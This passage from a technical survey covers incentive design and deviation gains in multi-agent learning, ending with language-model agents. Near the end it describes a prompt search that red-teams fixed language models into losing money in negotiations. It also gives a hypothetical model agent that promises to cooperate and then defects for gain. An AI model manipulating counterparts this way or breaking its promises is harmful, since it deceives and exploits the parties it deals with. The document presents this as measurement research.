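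The cost is zero exactly when the intended profile is already a Nash equilibrium. Monderer and Tennenholtz give an example in which two agents each choose a fast or a slow server. An agent alone on the fast server gets 6 and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, but each payoff halves if both choose the same server. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast server, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast server is now always better for the first agent and the slow one for the second, so they choose different servers and the outsider pays nothing. In the earlier stag hunt, promising 1.1 to anyone who hunts the stag alone would have the same effect.

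How the players respond to one another also affects the cost. Suppose the four players repeat the public goods game with a discount factor of 0.9, and each can choose only among always contributing, always keeping the unit and grim trigger. Making all four always contribute would cost 20 units in present value, because each could otherwise gain 5 by free riding. Making all four use grim trigger would cost nothing, although their contributions would be the same.

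That calculation assumes the outsider can see which policy each player has chosen. If a policy is random, a single contribution doesn't reveal the probability behind it. Monderer and Tennenholtz suggest that a system administrator could see the policies by inspecting the programs that users submit.

The formula applies to a single intended profile. If the outsider would accept any profile from a set, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard. *Game Implementation* (2022) proves that a stricter version, in which every acceptable strategy must also remain undominated, is NP-hard too, even with two players. Researchers had previously believed that this version was tractable.

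### Why potential-based shaping can't align incentives

Researchers often add rewards for intermediate progress to help agents learn. *Potential-based reward shaping* does this without changing which policies are best. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trace the method to work by Ng and colleagues on single agents, and report that Devlin and Kudenko later proved that it preserves the Nash equilibria of multi-agent games.

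The designer gives each state a number $\Phi_i(s)$, called its potential, and adds the following reward whenever the game moves from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$:

$$F_i(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_i(s_t)$$

Over $T$ steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_i(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi_i(s_T) - \Phi_i(s_0)$$

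If the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. The second depends only on the starting state, which no policy can affect. Shaping therefore lowers agent $i$'s return by the same constant, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi_i(s_0)]$, under every joint policy. A whole-return deviation gain is the difference between two returns, so the constant cancels and the gain stays the same, whether or not the joint policy is an equilibrium.

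Shaping can change one-step gains, which makes it look more effective than it is. Suppose three players always contribute in the repeated game with a discount factor of 0.9, and the fourth player's potential is 1 after a round in which it contributed and 0 otherwise. Contributing gives the fourth player an immediate bonus of 0.9 but subtracts 1 from its reward in the next round, which is worth 0.9 now. Over one step, keeping the unit appears to lose 0.4, because the player earns an extra 0.5 but misses the 0.9 bonus. Always keeping the unit still gives it a whole-return gain of 5.

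In a game with a fixed end, the potential of the final state has to be zero. Otherwise the last bonus is never taken back and becomes a real subsidy.

Shaping may still help agents find a strategy that would benefit them, as in Externality Mushrooms, where the benefits arrived late. In Commons Harvest, shaping would not reduce the selfish policy's advantage.

### Contracts that agents sign themselves

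Players have no reason to refuse a promised payment, but a fine requires either the power to collect it or the players' consent. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study agents that agree to transfers before they play. One agent proposes a contract in which the transfers add up to zero, and any other agent can veto it. If everyone accepts, the agents still choose their actions freely, but the contract changes their rewards automatically, so nobody can refuse to pay.

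In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3, so the deviation gain at mutual cooperation is 1. Under the contract, anyone who defects pays the other player 1.5. A lone defector now ends with −1.5 instead of 0, and cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players have reason to sign, because they expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it.

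Christoffersen and colleagues contrast contracts with *gifting*, in which agents can give each other reward whenever they like. Gifting doesn't change a game's Nash equilibria. Once its partner has cooperated, a selfish agent has no reason to give reward, so the partner can't count on receiving any.

Their main theorem concerns *subgame-perfect* equilibria, in which no agent can gain by deviating from any state, including states that play never reaches, so agents cannot rely on empty threats. If all agents see the full state and the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every such equilibrium maximizes welfare. At these equilibria, the deviation gains in the game with contracts are zero, including the gain from vetoing.

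The proof also shows that the proposer can take the whole gain by asking each of the others for a signing payment that leaves them no better off than without a contract. In the public goods game, the proposer could combine a fine on free riders with a signing payment of 1 from each of the other three. Everyone would contribute and earn 2 from the game, but after the signing payments the proposer would have 5 and the others 1 each, which is what they would have had if nobody had contributed. Christoffersen and colleagues call this result clearly unfair in some applications.

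The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in several games, including Harvest and Cleanup. Training lasted one million steps in the one-round games and ten million in the longer ones. Contracts were compared with gifting, separate selfish training and a central controller that maximised welfare. In the public goods game, the multiplier is 1.2, so each player earns 0.2 when everyone contributes fully. The gain from free riding is 0.4 with two players, 0.7 with four and 0.85 with eight, so the fine needed to remove it is much larger than what each player earns from cooperation.

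Christoffersen and colleagues report that their training method achieved welfare close to or higher than the central controller's in complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest. High welfare alone doesn't show that training reached the kind of equilibrium for which the theorem implies zero deviation gains.

### Balancing the budget while leaving nobody worse off

The signing payment is one way to divide the benefits of cooperation. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes every way to divide them when transfers must add up to zero and no agent may end up worse off than before. The second requirement is called *individual rationality*, or participation.

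Together, the two requirements rule out any target with a lower total payoff than the starting point, because transfers can't create the money to compensate the losers. If the target's total is higher by $S$, every acceptable scheme gives agent $i$ its old payoff plus a share $\eta_i$ of $S$, where the shares are non-negative and add up to 1. In the public goods game, $S$ is 4. Equal shares leave each player with 2 and require no transfers at full contribution, while giving all of $S$ to one player produces the contract that pays 5, 1, 1 and 1.

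An outcome can raise total welfare and still leave some agents unwilling to take part. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, two agents have payoffs of 0 and −16 at the original equilibrium, and 12 and −20 at the outcome with the highest total. The total rises by 8, but the second agent loses 4. If the first agent pays the second 8, they end up with 4 and −12, so each gains 4 over the original equilibrium. Any payment between 4 and 12 leaves neither agent worse off than at that equilibrium.

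A regulator that values some agents' payoffs more than others' may prefer a different target, and two agents are then harder to regulate than three. At an equilibrium, a small change in an agent's action doesn't affect its own payoff. With two agents and a balanced budget, any change in the total must therefore come from the other agent's payoff. If each agent's action affects the total, both can benefit by changing their actions slightly together, so the target isn't efficient. Yan and colleagues prove that adding a third agent, which can absorb part of the transfers, removes this problem.

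Their results cover games with smooth, concave payoffs. They design the transfers to make the target an equilibrium with zero deviation gains. They also note that, in some games where agents have private information, earlier theorems rule out combining efficiency, participation and a balanced budget.

### When the payer can't see who deviated

Most of these schemes assume that the payer can tell who deviated. Suppose the designer of the public goods game sees only the size of the pot. Let $t_i(k)$ be the transfer to player $i$ when the pot contains $k$ contributions. To stop each player from free riding alone, the designer needs

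$$t_i(4) - t_i(3) \geq 0.5 \quad \text{for every player } i$$

Adding these conditions for all four players shows that total transfers must be at least 2 units higher when everybody contributes than when one player doesn't. With a balanced budget, both totals are zero, so no such scheme exists. The designer could fine everyone 0.5 whenever the pot is short and keep the money, but this would punish three contributors for one player's choice.

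Christoffersen and colleagues use a related condition, *detectable deviations*, which requires that deviations by different agents lead to different next states. A contract then needs to depend only on the states, which makes it much simpler than one that depends on every agent's actions.

The designer can also inspect occasionally. If the designer catches a free rider with probability $q$, the fine has to be at least $0.5/q$. When $q$ is 0.1, the fine has to be at least 5, twice what a lone free rider earns. If the fine can't exceed the free rider's payoff of 2.5, the designer has to catch free riders at least one time in five.

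### What happens when payments stop

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, trained a planner to set payments for two learning agents, then switched it off. The planner wants to increase welfare $W$, which doesn't include the payments. Payments affect $W$ only by changing what the agents learn, so the planner predicts each agent's next update $\Delta\theta_i$ and how that update will affect welfare:

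$$W(\theta + \Delta\theta) \approx W(\theta) + \sum_i (\Delta\theta_i)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_i} W(\theta)$$

It then changes the payments to increase this sum. In words, it pays agents to learn in directions that help the group.

Baumann and colleagues describe each game by its *greed*, the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator, and its *fear*, the extra payoff from defecting against a defector. When greed is positive, it equals the deviation gain at mutual cooperation. They tracked greed and fear with the payments included, so they measured deviation gains in these small games. In the prisoner's dilemma, both quantities soon fell below zero.

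The agents started with a 25% chance of cooperating and played 4,000 episodes with the planner, then 4,000 without it. The percentages are how often both cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | Deviation gain at mutual cooperation, without payments | Never a planner | With the planner | After switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 0.5 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
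| Stag hunt | 0 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, but each still does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Cooperation lasted only in the stag hunt, the one game where the gain without payments was zero. To predict whether cooperation will survive the end of a payment scheme, researchers should therefore measure the gain at the cooperative policy under the original rewards.

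In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to punishing defection once cooperation was common. Payments fell towards zero as defection became rare, as fines do in the public goods game. But cooperation collapsed when the planner was removed, because the threat of punishment had been sustaining it.

Baumann and colleagues also ran a version in which the payments had to add up to zero. Mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and stayed at 98.9% in chicken. In the stag hunt, it fell to 69.2% with a standard deviation of 45.3, about what seven successful runs and three failures would produce. They suggest that the planner needed to make mutual defection less attractive, which redistribution can't do. But redistribution could also have solved the game by making a lone defector pay the cooperator slightly more than 1. Cooperating would then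 always be better, and the planner could transfer up to 3. The failures therefore seem to come from what the planner learned, not from the balanced-budget requirement.

In the main results, the planner also knows the agents' exact expected payoffs. When it had to estimate them from play, mutual cooperation fell to 61.3% in the prisoner's dilemma, and average payments rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round.

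### Paying without knowing how agents learn

Baumann and colleagues' planner has to predict its agents' updates, which is difficult when other people own the agents. *IQ-Flow* (Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure, 2023) instead bases the payments on recorded experience. It uses the records to estimate each action's value under the agent's original reward, its reward including payments, and the total reward of all agents.

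For each recorded situation, the system holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the action that is best for the agent, including payments, with the action that is best for the group. If the two differ, it adjusts the payments until the action best for the group is also best for the agent. An optional penalty discourages payments to agents that would have cooperated anyway. In one round of the public goods game, the system would stop at payments of just over 0.5, when contributing becomes more rewarding than keeping the unit.

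This comes close to constraining deviation gains. If the cooperative action is the agent's best choice in every state and the value estimates are correct, no deviation can be profitable. But the system checks only which action has the highest estimated value, so it doesn't measure how much an agent could gain by deviating, and it can miss a profitable deviation if the estimates are wrong. The payments are added to the agents' rewards and don't have to sum to zero.

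Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure report that IQ-Flow outperformed an earlier incentive-learning method in the game Escape Room and in a two-player version of Cleanup. In Cleanup, agents also learned better with IQ-Flow's pretrained payments than with a shared reward.

### Payments that adjust to the reward scale

A fixed payment stops working if the rewards grow. If every payoff in the public goods game became ten times as large, free riding would gain 5, and a fine of 0.5 would leave 4.5 of it. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, address this with DRIVE, a method in which agents exchange differences in reward:

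1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it sent from its own.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the contract example, an agent that keeps defecting against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator averages −3. The reply is −3, so the defector ends with −3 and the cooperator with 0. DRIVE thus swaps their payoffs, which makes cooperation better whatever the other agent does. The swap still works if all rewards are scaled or shifted by the same amount, because the replies are computed from the rewards.

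The full swap happens only if the cooperator's average has fallen to −3. After a long period of mutual cooperation, the average is about −1, so a single defection brings a reply of −1. The defector then ends with about −1, which is what it would have earned by cooperating, so it gains or loses almost nothing from a first defection.

The exchange also lets an agent gain by sending false replies. When both agents cooperate and get −1, an honest reply is 0. An agent that replies −1 instead lowers its partner's adjusted reward to −2 and raises its own to 0, for a gain of 1. That is as much as it could gain by defecting in the original game, and a more negative reply would gain more. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies are a weakness. A deviation gain for such a system should be measured with the deviator free to change its replies as well as its actions.

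With more than two agents, the adjustments needn't sum to zero. Suppose one player in the public goods game keeps free riding and is the only one to send its reward. Its reward drops from 2.5 to 1.5, but each of the three contributors' rewards rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The adjusted rewards add up to 9, although the game produced only 7. This is harmless as a training signal, but real payments would need another 2 units from outside the game.

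Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, coin-collecting games with two and four agents, and a harvesting game with 12. They ran each method 20 times, with constant rewards and with four patterns of change. With constant rewards, agents using DRIVE or MATE, an earlier method with fixed payments, cooperated most in the coin and harvesting games. When rewards changed, MATE usually did worse, sometimes worse than agents without payments. DRIVE was largely unaffected by three of the patterns. In the fourth, rewards occasionally came close to zero, and cooperation dipped but recovered.

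The experiments measured cooperation by the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated, the share of collected coins that matched the collecting agent's colour, and how long the apples lasted. They didn't measure deviation gains. The argument that cooperation is best for each agent is based on the adjusted payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma.

### Pricing for large populations

Calculating a separate best response for every agent becomes impractical in a large population. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) replaces interchangeable agents with an infinite population that uses one shared policy. A single agent can't affect such a population, so one search for a best response is enough.

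Their algorithm, AMID, repeats two stages. It first improves the shared policy over several hundred steps until it is close to an equilibrium under the current prices or rules. It then works backwards through those steps to find how a small change in the rules would affect the designer's objective, and adjusts the rules accordingly. The Nash equilibrium is therefore a constraint, as in the general welfare problem, and the researchers report the largest deviation gain to show how nearly the policy satisfies it.

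If no agent can gain by deviating from a policy in the infinite population, then in a game with $N$ agents, an agent can provably gain at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{N}$ by deviating from it. A hundred times as many agents makes this bound ten times smaller. The training objective includes an entropy bonus, which can hide some of the gain. In the auctions with four rounds and about 100 possible bids, the bonus could hide at most about 0.02, on a scale where items are worth between 0 and 1.

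In one test, people on a beach wanted to be near a bar but away from crowds, and AMID learned prices for each spot that reduced congestion. In other tests, a neural network set the rules of auctions with several rounds. These auctions earned more revenue than ordinary first-price auctions and those produced by several alternative training methods, and the predicted revenue was accurate with as few as about 100 bidders. Neither objective was social welfare. The beach payments weren't returned to the people who made them, and a seller's revenue can rise at the bidders' expense.

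### Reward programs written by a language model

Urgun and Gungor had a language model write reward functions for two agents in the cooking game Overcooked. The model wrote four programs in each of two rounds. They trained new agents with every valid program and chose the best program by the original reward for delivering soup. Before the second round, they gave the model information about the results of the first.

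| Kitchen layout | Original reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

Urgun and Gungor report a nearly 12-fold increase in deliveries in Coordination Ring, from 0.15 to 7.65 per episode, but those figures give a 51-fold increase. Each delivery earns 20, so a return of 13 corresponds to 0.65 deliveries. An increase from 0.65 to 7.65 would be nearly 12-fold, which suggests that 0.15 is a misprint for 0.65.

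The agents share the reward for deliveries, so their interests didn't conflict before the programs added bonuses. The programs helped the agents learn to coordinate, but could also have introduced a conflict, since they may give the two agents different bonuses and don't have to be potential-based. Choosing programs by the original reward guards against bonuses that hurt the team, but doesn't show whether either agent could gain by deviating.

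The study does report *incentive alignment*, the correlation between the two agents' bonuses over time, but this isn't a substitute for the deviation gain. Two agents that receive the same bonuses for useless behaviour would score 1. The contract in the prisoner's dilemma removes the entire gain from defecting, but it would score −1 because one player pays whatever the other receives.

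## Group deviations and agents that adapt

The definition of the deviation gain assumes that one agent changes its policy alone and that the others do not change theirs in response. Both assumptions can fail once agents are in use. Several agents may change their policies together if one company owns them or if they agree on a plan. Agents that are still learning will change their policies when someone starts to exploit them.

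### When several players move together

If nobody contributes in the public goods game, each player has 1 and would drop to 0.5 by contributing alone. Two players who contribute together still get 1 each, but three would get 1.5 each, and all four would get 2. NashConv is 0 when nobody contributes, although a group of three could raise total welfare from 4 to 7 by contributing together.

Acting as a group also changes the incentives at full contribution. If one player free rides, a company that owns only that player gains 0.5. A company that owns two players, including the free rider, gains nothing, because its other player loses 0.5. A company that owns three loses 0.5 in total.

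Group deviations can also lower welfare. Suppose three players hold 2 units each, and each may name one of the others. If two players name the same person, that person loses both units, the two players gain half a unit each, and the remaining unit is lost. Otherwise nothing happens. When nobody names anyone, a player can't gain by acting alone, so every deviation gain is zero. But two players can name the third together, which raises their payoffs from 2 to 2.5 each, leaves the third with nothing, and cuts welfare from 6 to 5.

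### Strong equilibrium

In 1959, Robert Aumann proposed *strong equilibrium*, a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. At a strong equilibrium, no group of players can all do better by changing their policies together while everyone else's policies stay fixed. Single players count as groups, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The public goods game has no strong equilibrium, because nobody contributes at its only Nash equilibrium and any three players can all do better by contributing together.

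Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, prove that a game with randomly drawn payoffs has zero probability of having a strong equilibrium in which any player randomises. Many games have a Nash equilibrium only because players may randomise, so nearly all of these games have no strong equilibrium.

A weaker condition, *k-strong equilibrium*, applies only to groups of up to $k$ players. Universal free riding is a k-strong equilibrium for $k = 2$ but not for $k = 3$. Another weaker condition, *coalition-proof equilibrium*, does not count group plans that some of the group's members would then abandon. Even a coalition-proof equilibrium may not exist. Liu and colleagues adapt a game from 1987 in which three players vote on how to rank themselves. If at least two submit the same ranking, the player ranked first gets three coins, the second gets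 two and the last gets none. Whatever the current division, the two players with the fewest coins can both get more by agreeing on a ranking that puts them first and second.

Checking for a strong equilibrium also takes a lot of computation. A system with 20 agents has 1,048,575 possible groups. If each agent has ten policies to choose from, a single group of five has 100,000 joint deviations.

Testing fixed actions is enough to tell whether a single player can gain by deviating, but Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2017) show in *On the Verification and Computation of Strong Nash Equilibrium* that for groups, random deviations must be checked too. In their example, two players each get 1, and no fixed pair of actions would make both better off. But if both randomise equally between two other actions, each does better on average. Gatti et al. also prove that checking a given joint policy takes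 polynomial time when the number of players is fixed, but the number of groups to check doubles with each additional player.

### Minimising the gains of groups

Since a strong equilibrium may not exist, Liu and colleagues look for the joint policy that leaves groups with the least to gain. For a group $S$, let $\pi'_S$ be its members' new policies and $\pi_{-S}$ everyone else's present ones. The *coalition exploitability* of $\pi$ is the largest average gain per member:

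$$\max_{S} \max_{\pi'_S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left[ J_i(\pi'_S, \pi_{-S}) - J_i(\pi) \right]$$

Their *minimum average-strong equilibrium*, or MASE, is a joint policy that makes this number as small as possible. A MASE exists in every finite game because a continuous quantity always reaches its minimum on a closed and bounded set. Using the average assumes that members can compensate one another, so a deviation counts even if one member loses by it. With the average, it is again enough to check fixed joint actions, a shortcut that strong equilibrium lacks.

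If each player in the public goods game contributes with probability $p$, a single player gains $0.5p$ by switching to never contributing. Three players who switch together to always contributing gain $0.5(1-p)$ each, and four players who do so gain $1-p$ each.

| Probability of contributing | One player's gain | Average gain for three | Average gain for four | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
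| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Each row's largest gain is lowest at $p = 2/3$, where it is one third. The MASE therefore has much higher welfare than the Nash equilibrium, but lower welfare than full contribution. The improvement over the Nash equilibrium is due to the group of all players, whose average gain is always the highest possible welfare minus current welfare, divided by the number of players. A wasteful outcome therefore can't have low coalition exploitability.

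The prisoner's dilemma that Liu and colleagues use has the same tension. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner gets 0. At the MASE, a coin toss decides which player defects and which cooperates, so each gets 0.5 on average. A player could raise its own average to 0.6 by always defecting, and the pair could raise both averages to 0.6 by agreeing to cooperate, so the coalition exploitability is 0.1. It is 0.4 under both mutual cooperation, where a single player gains by defecting, and mutual defection, where the pair gains by cooperating.

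To find a MASE, Liu and colleagues set up a zero-sum game between two programs. It resembles the earlier game between a coordinator and a deviator, except that the deviator can now move a whole group:

1. The *correlator* picks a joint action for all the players. It chooses the one that would have left the deviator with the least against the deviator's past choices, after adding random noise to the scores.
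2. The deviator picks a group and a joint action for it, using the correlator's past choices in the same way.
3. After many rounds, the correlator's choices form a lottery over joint actions. The lottery's distance from the minimum shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

Listing every joint action would be impractical in a large game, so the algorithm divides the players into small overlapping clusters, solves each cluster and makes the solutions agree where they overlap. This works well when each player affects only a few others, as in a line where players affect only their neighbours, but it doesn't help in the public goods game, where everybody affects everybody. Liu and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that any algorithm's running time must grow exponentially with how interconnected the players are.

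The running time also grows with the number of groups on the list, so a large system still needs a short list. The larger experiments covered only single players and pairs. Even so, the coalition exploitability of standard learning algorithms rose as the games got bigger. In smaller random games, the correlated equilibrium that left groups the least to gain from deviating came close to the MASE, which suggests that designers can often protect against group deviations without giving individuals a reason to deviate.

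### When the other agents retrain

Retraining differs from a built-in reaction such as grim trigger because it replaces the policy. Suppose three players in the repeated public goods game always contribute, and the discount factor is 0.9. Against these frozen policies, a free rider gains 5 in discounted return. If the three are still learning and stop contributing for good after $m$ rounds of exploitation, the free rider gets 2.5 per round for $m$ rounds and 1 per round afterwards, instead of 2 throughout. Its discounted return then changes by $5 - 15 \times 0.9^m$.

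| Rounds before the others stop contributing | Gain against frozen policies | Actual change in the free rider's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −8.5 |
| 5 | 5 | −3.9 |
| 10 | 5 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Never | 5 | 5 |

The frozen gain can also be too low. In the earlier stag hunt, it is zero when both players hunt hares for 1 each. But if one player switches to the stag, the partner's best response is to hunt the stag too. If the partner takes five rounds to learn this, the first player gets 0 in each of those rounds and 4 in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first player's return rises from 10 to 23.6.

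### Exploiting agents that adapt

An agent can also learn within a single game while its network's weights stay fixed, by changing its behaviour as it sees more of its partner's actions. This is *in-context learning*, and other agents can exploit it.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to explain how such exploitation can lead to cooperation. The best way to play against a simple learner is *extortion*, which means rewarding it for cooperating but keeping the larger share. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation. Earlier methods of this kind usually had to make assumptions about how the partner learned, or strictly separate fast learners from the slower agents that shaped them.

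Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues removed both requirements in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against random strategies, each with one probability of cooperating in the first round and a separate one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which partner they had.

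The researchers trained agents with either advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, or predictive policy improvement (PPI), which trains a network to predict how games unfold and uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead before each action. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other, but they ended in mutual defection if they trained only with other learners or were told which partner they faced.

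To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into three steps:

1. They trained an agent only against the random strategies. It learned to identify its partner during a game and switch to the best response.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit it, earning about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C.
3. They trained two of these exploiters against each other. With PPI, both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training. With A2C, pairs moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed.

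A reward of 1.25 is more than mutual cooperation can give. An exploiter could earn it by cooperating in three quarters of the rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The partner would then get 0.5, the most it can get when the exploiter gets 1.25. This is still better for the partner than the 0 from mutual defection, so an agent that only looks for its best response can end up accepting the unequal split. Weis and colleagues suspect that the A2C exploiter found a more complicated strategy than this, because its behaviour during the game was irregular.

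The second step is the same search researchers use to estimate a deviation gain, run against a frozen network that still adapts during play. To get the gain, one would have to subtract what the frozen agent earns against a copy of itself from the exploiter's reward. The PPI exploiter's gain would be about 0.9 per round if the copies defected against each other, and zero if they cooperated.

The third step shows that a gain measured against a frozen partner may be a poor guide to what happens when the partner also trains. Two exploiters that reach full cooperation get 1 each, and two that collapse get 0. Both results are below the 1.25 that the A2C exploiter earned with its frozen partner.

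Cooperation at the end of training doesn't establish that the gains are zero, either. Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds as a substitute for an endless game and consider this long enough for their small networks. But an agent that can count rounds could defect in the last one and get 2 instead of 1, because its partner would have no chance to respond. They also prove that PPI has stable points, where no agent's model can improve its predictions, but an agent at such a point may still be able to earn more by deviating.

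### When partners change

An agent may also meet partners it never trained with. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two players each get 1 if at least one of them works, and any player who works loses 0.4.

| Pair | Payoffs | Deviation gains | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One works, one free rides | 0.6 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1.6 |
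| Both work | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Both free ride | 0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 |

Training can easily settle on the first row, where neither player can gain by switching. If the workers and free riders from many such pairs are then paired again at random, a quarter of the new pairs will contain two free riders, and average welfare will fall to 1.1. Any two agents that always work would produce 1.2 together, even though each has a positive deviation gain.

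Qu and colleagues found this pattern in a kitchen game based on Overcooked. Agents trained with a standard method always ended up with one partner doing the work, and many failed when paired with agents from other runs. They then trained each agent with an adversary in place of its partner. The adversary tried to lower the agent's reward but was penalized for straying too far from the partner's real policy. This made it risky to rely on the partner, so both agents learned to work, and they performed as well with new partners as in training. In a pursuit game, the same method slightly lowered performance with familiar partners but made it much more reliable with new ones.

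### Which quantity to report

| Setting | Quantity to report |
|---|---|
| Separate owners whose agents keep fixed policies | Each agent's deviation gain |
| One owner with several agents, or agents that can agree on a plan | The gain of each group that could form, each member's share of it and the change in welfare |
| Agents that adapt during a game but have fixed weights | The whole-return gain over complete games, found by training a deviator against the frozen weights |
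| Agents that continue to train | The change in the deviator's return over the whole period of retraining, with the others' learning rule and how often they update |
| Agents that will meet new partners | Each agent's return and deviation gain with partners from separate training runs |

If the members of a group can pay one another, their average gain is the right summary. If they can't, a group deviation needs to benefit every member, so the smallest gain matters more. When agents continue to train, the gain measured with the other agents' policies frozen is still worth reporting beside the longer-run gain, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how those agents will learn.

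## Deviation incentives among language-model agents

When an agent is a language model, its policy is its rule for producing text. Given everything in its context, the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. The agent's behavior also depends on the prompt, the model's weights, the sampling settings, and the memory and tools that the surrounding software provides, and the agent's owner can change any of these. A deviation could therefore be one extra line in the prompt, a fine-tuned copy of the model, or a new strategy for what to tell the other agents.

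Hao and colleagues call the action space of language-model agents combinatorial and open-ended. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{250}$ possible messages of 50 tokens. They also describe a framework called LLM-Nash, which treats an agent's choice of reasoning prompt as its strategy. At an LLM-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its prompt, but its owner might still gain by fine-tuning the model.

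An agent's messages can matter as much as its actions. Suppose four language models talk before a single round of the public goods game. Three of them contribute if the fourth promises to contribute, and otherwise keep their units. The fourth currently promises and contributes, so everyone gets 2. If it announces that it will keep its unit, nobody contributes and it gets 1. If it promises to contribute and then keeps its unit, it gets 2.5. A search limited to honest deviators would find no gain, although the true gain is 0.5.

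A search can't try every prompt, message and set of weights, so the best deviation it finds gives only a lower bound on the gain, as with the learned deviators described earlier. An upper bound has to come from another source, such as the rules of the game. In this example no player can get more than 2.5, so the gain can't exceed 0.5.

### Searching over prompts

Searching for deviations takes the least compute when only the prompt changes. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) kept one language model fixed and looked for the prompt that would earn its opponent the most. Their program rewrites each candidate prompt in several ways, plays games with every version, keeps the most profitable ones and repeats. Because the opponent's profit is the only selection criterion, nobody has to specify in advance what manipulation looks like.

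In one of their games, two players divide 100 units, and each has costs of 30. Any agreement therefore leaves a total profit of 40, but both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers tested the original and improved opponents in 20 games each.

| Fixed model | Opponent's profit before the search | Opponent's profit after the search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | 44.5 |
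| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | 43.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | 36.4 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 18.9 |

An average profit above 40 means that the fixed model lost money on average, even though it could have walked away with zero profit. Five of the six models lost money on average. The better prompts only moved money from one player to the other, so these gains don't show a conflict with social welfare.

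When a model has only two possible actions, researchers can also estimate an upper bound on the deviation gain. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) tests models in a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. An opponent chose its actions using half of each model's replies and was scored against the other half. Against GPT-6 Luna, the opponent gained 23.6% of its equilibrium payoff when the model chose unaided, but only 3.7% when the model could use a randomiser. With the randomiser, the upper confidence bound was 18.5%, even for an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities. Researchers cannot calculate such a bound for a negotiation by listing every possible message.

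### When withholding help gains nothing

Agents can also fail to cooperate when they have no incentive to deviate. Suppose the pot in the public goods game quadruples instead of doubling. A contributor then gets back the unit it gave, and each of the other three agents gets 1 more unit. Every joint policy is a Nash equilibrium with zero deviation gains, but welfare is 4 if nobody contributes and 16 if everybody does.

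Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested language models in a similar situation. Ten agents, all running the same model, each have two tasks at a time. A task requires four of 100 pieces of information, which are initially divided among the agents. Whoever submits a completed task earns $10,000. Agents can see who holds each piece, ask for it, and send copies. They are prompted to cooperate and maximise the system's total revenue. Sending information doesn't affect the sender's own revenue, so withholding it brings no direct gain.

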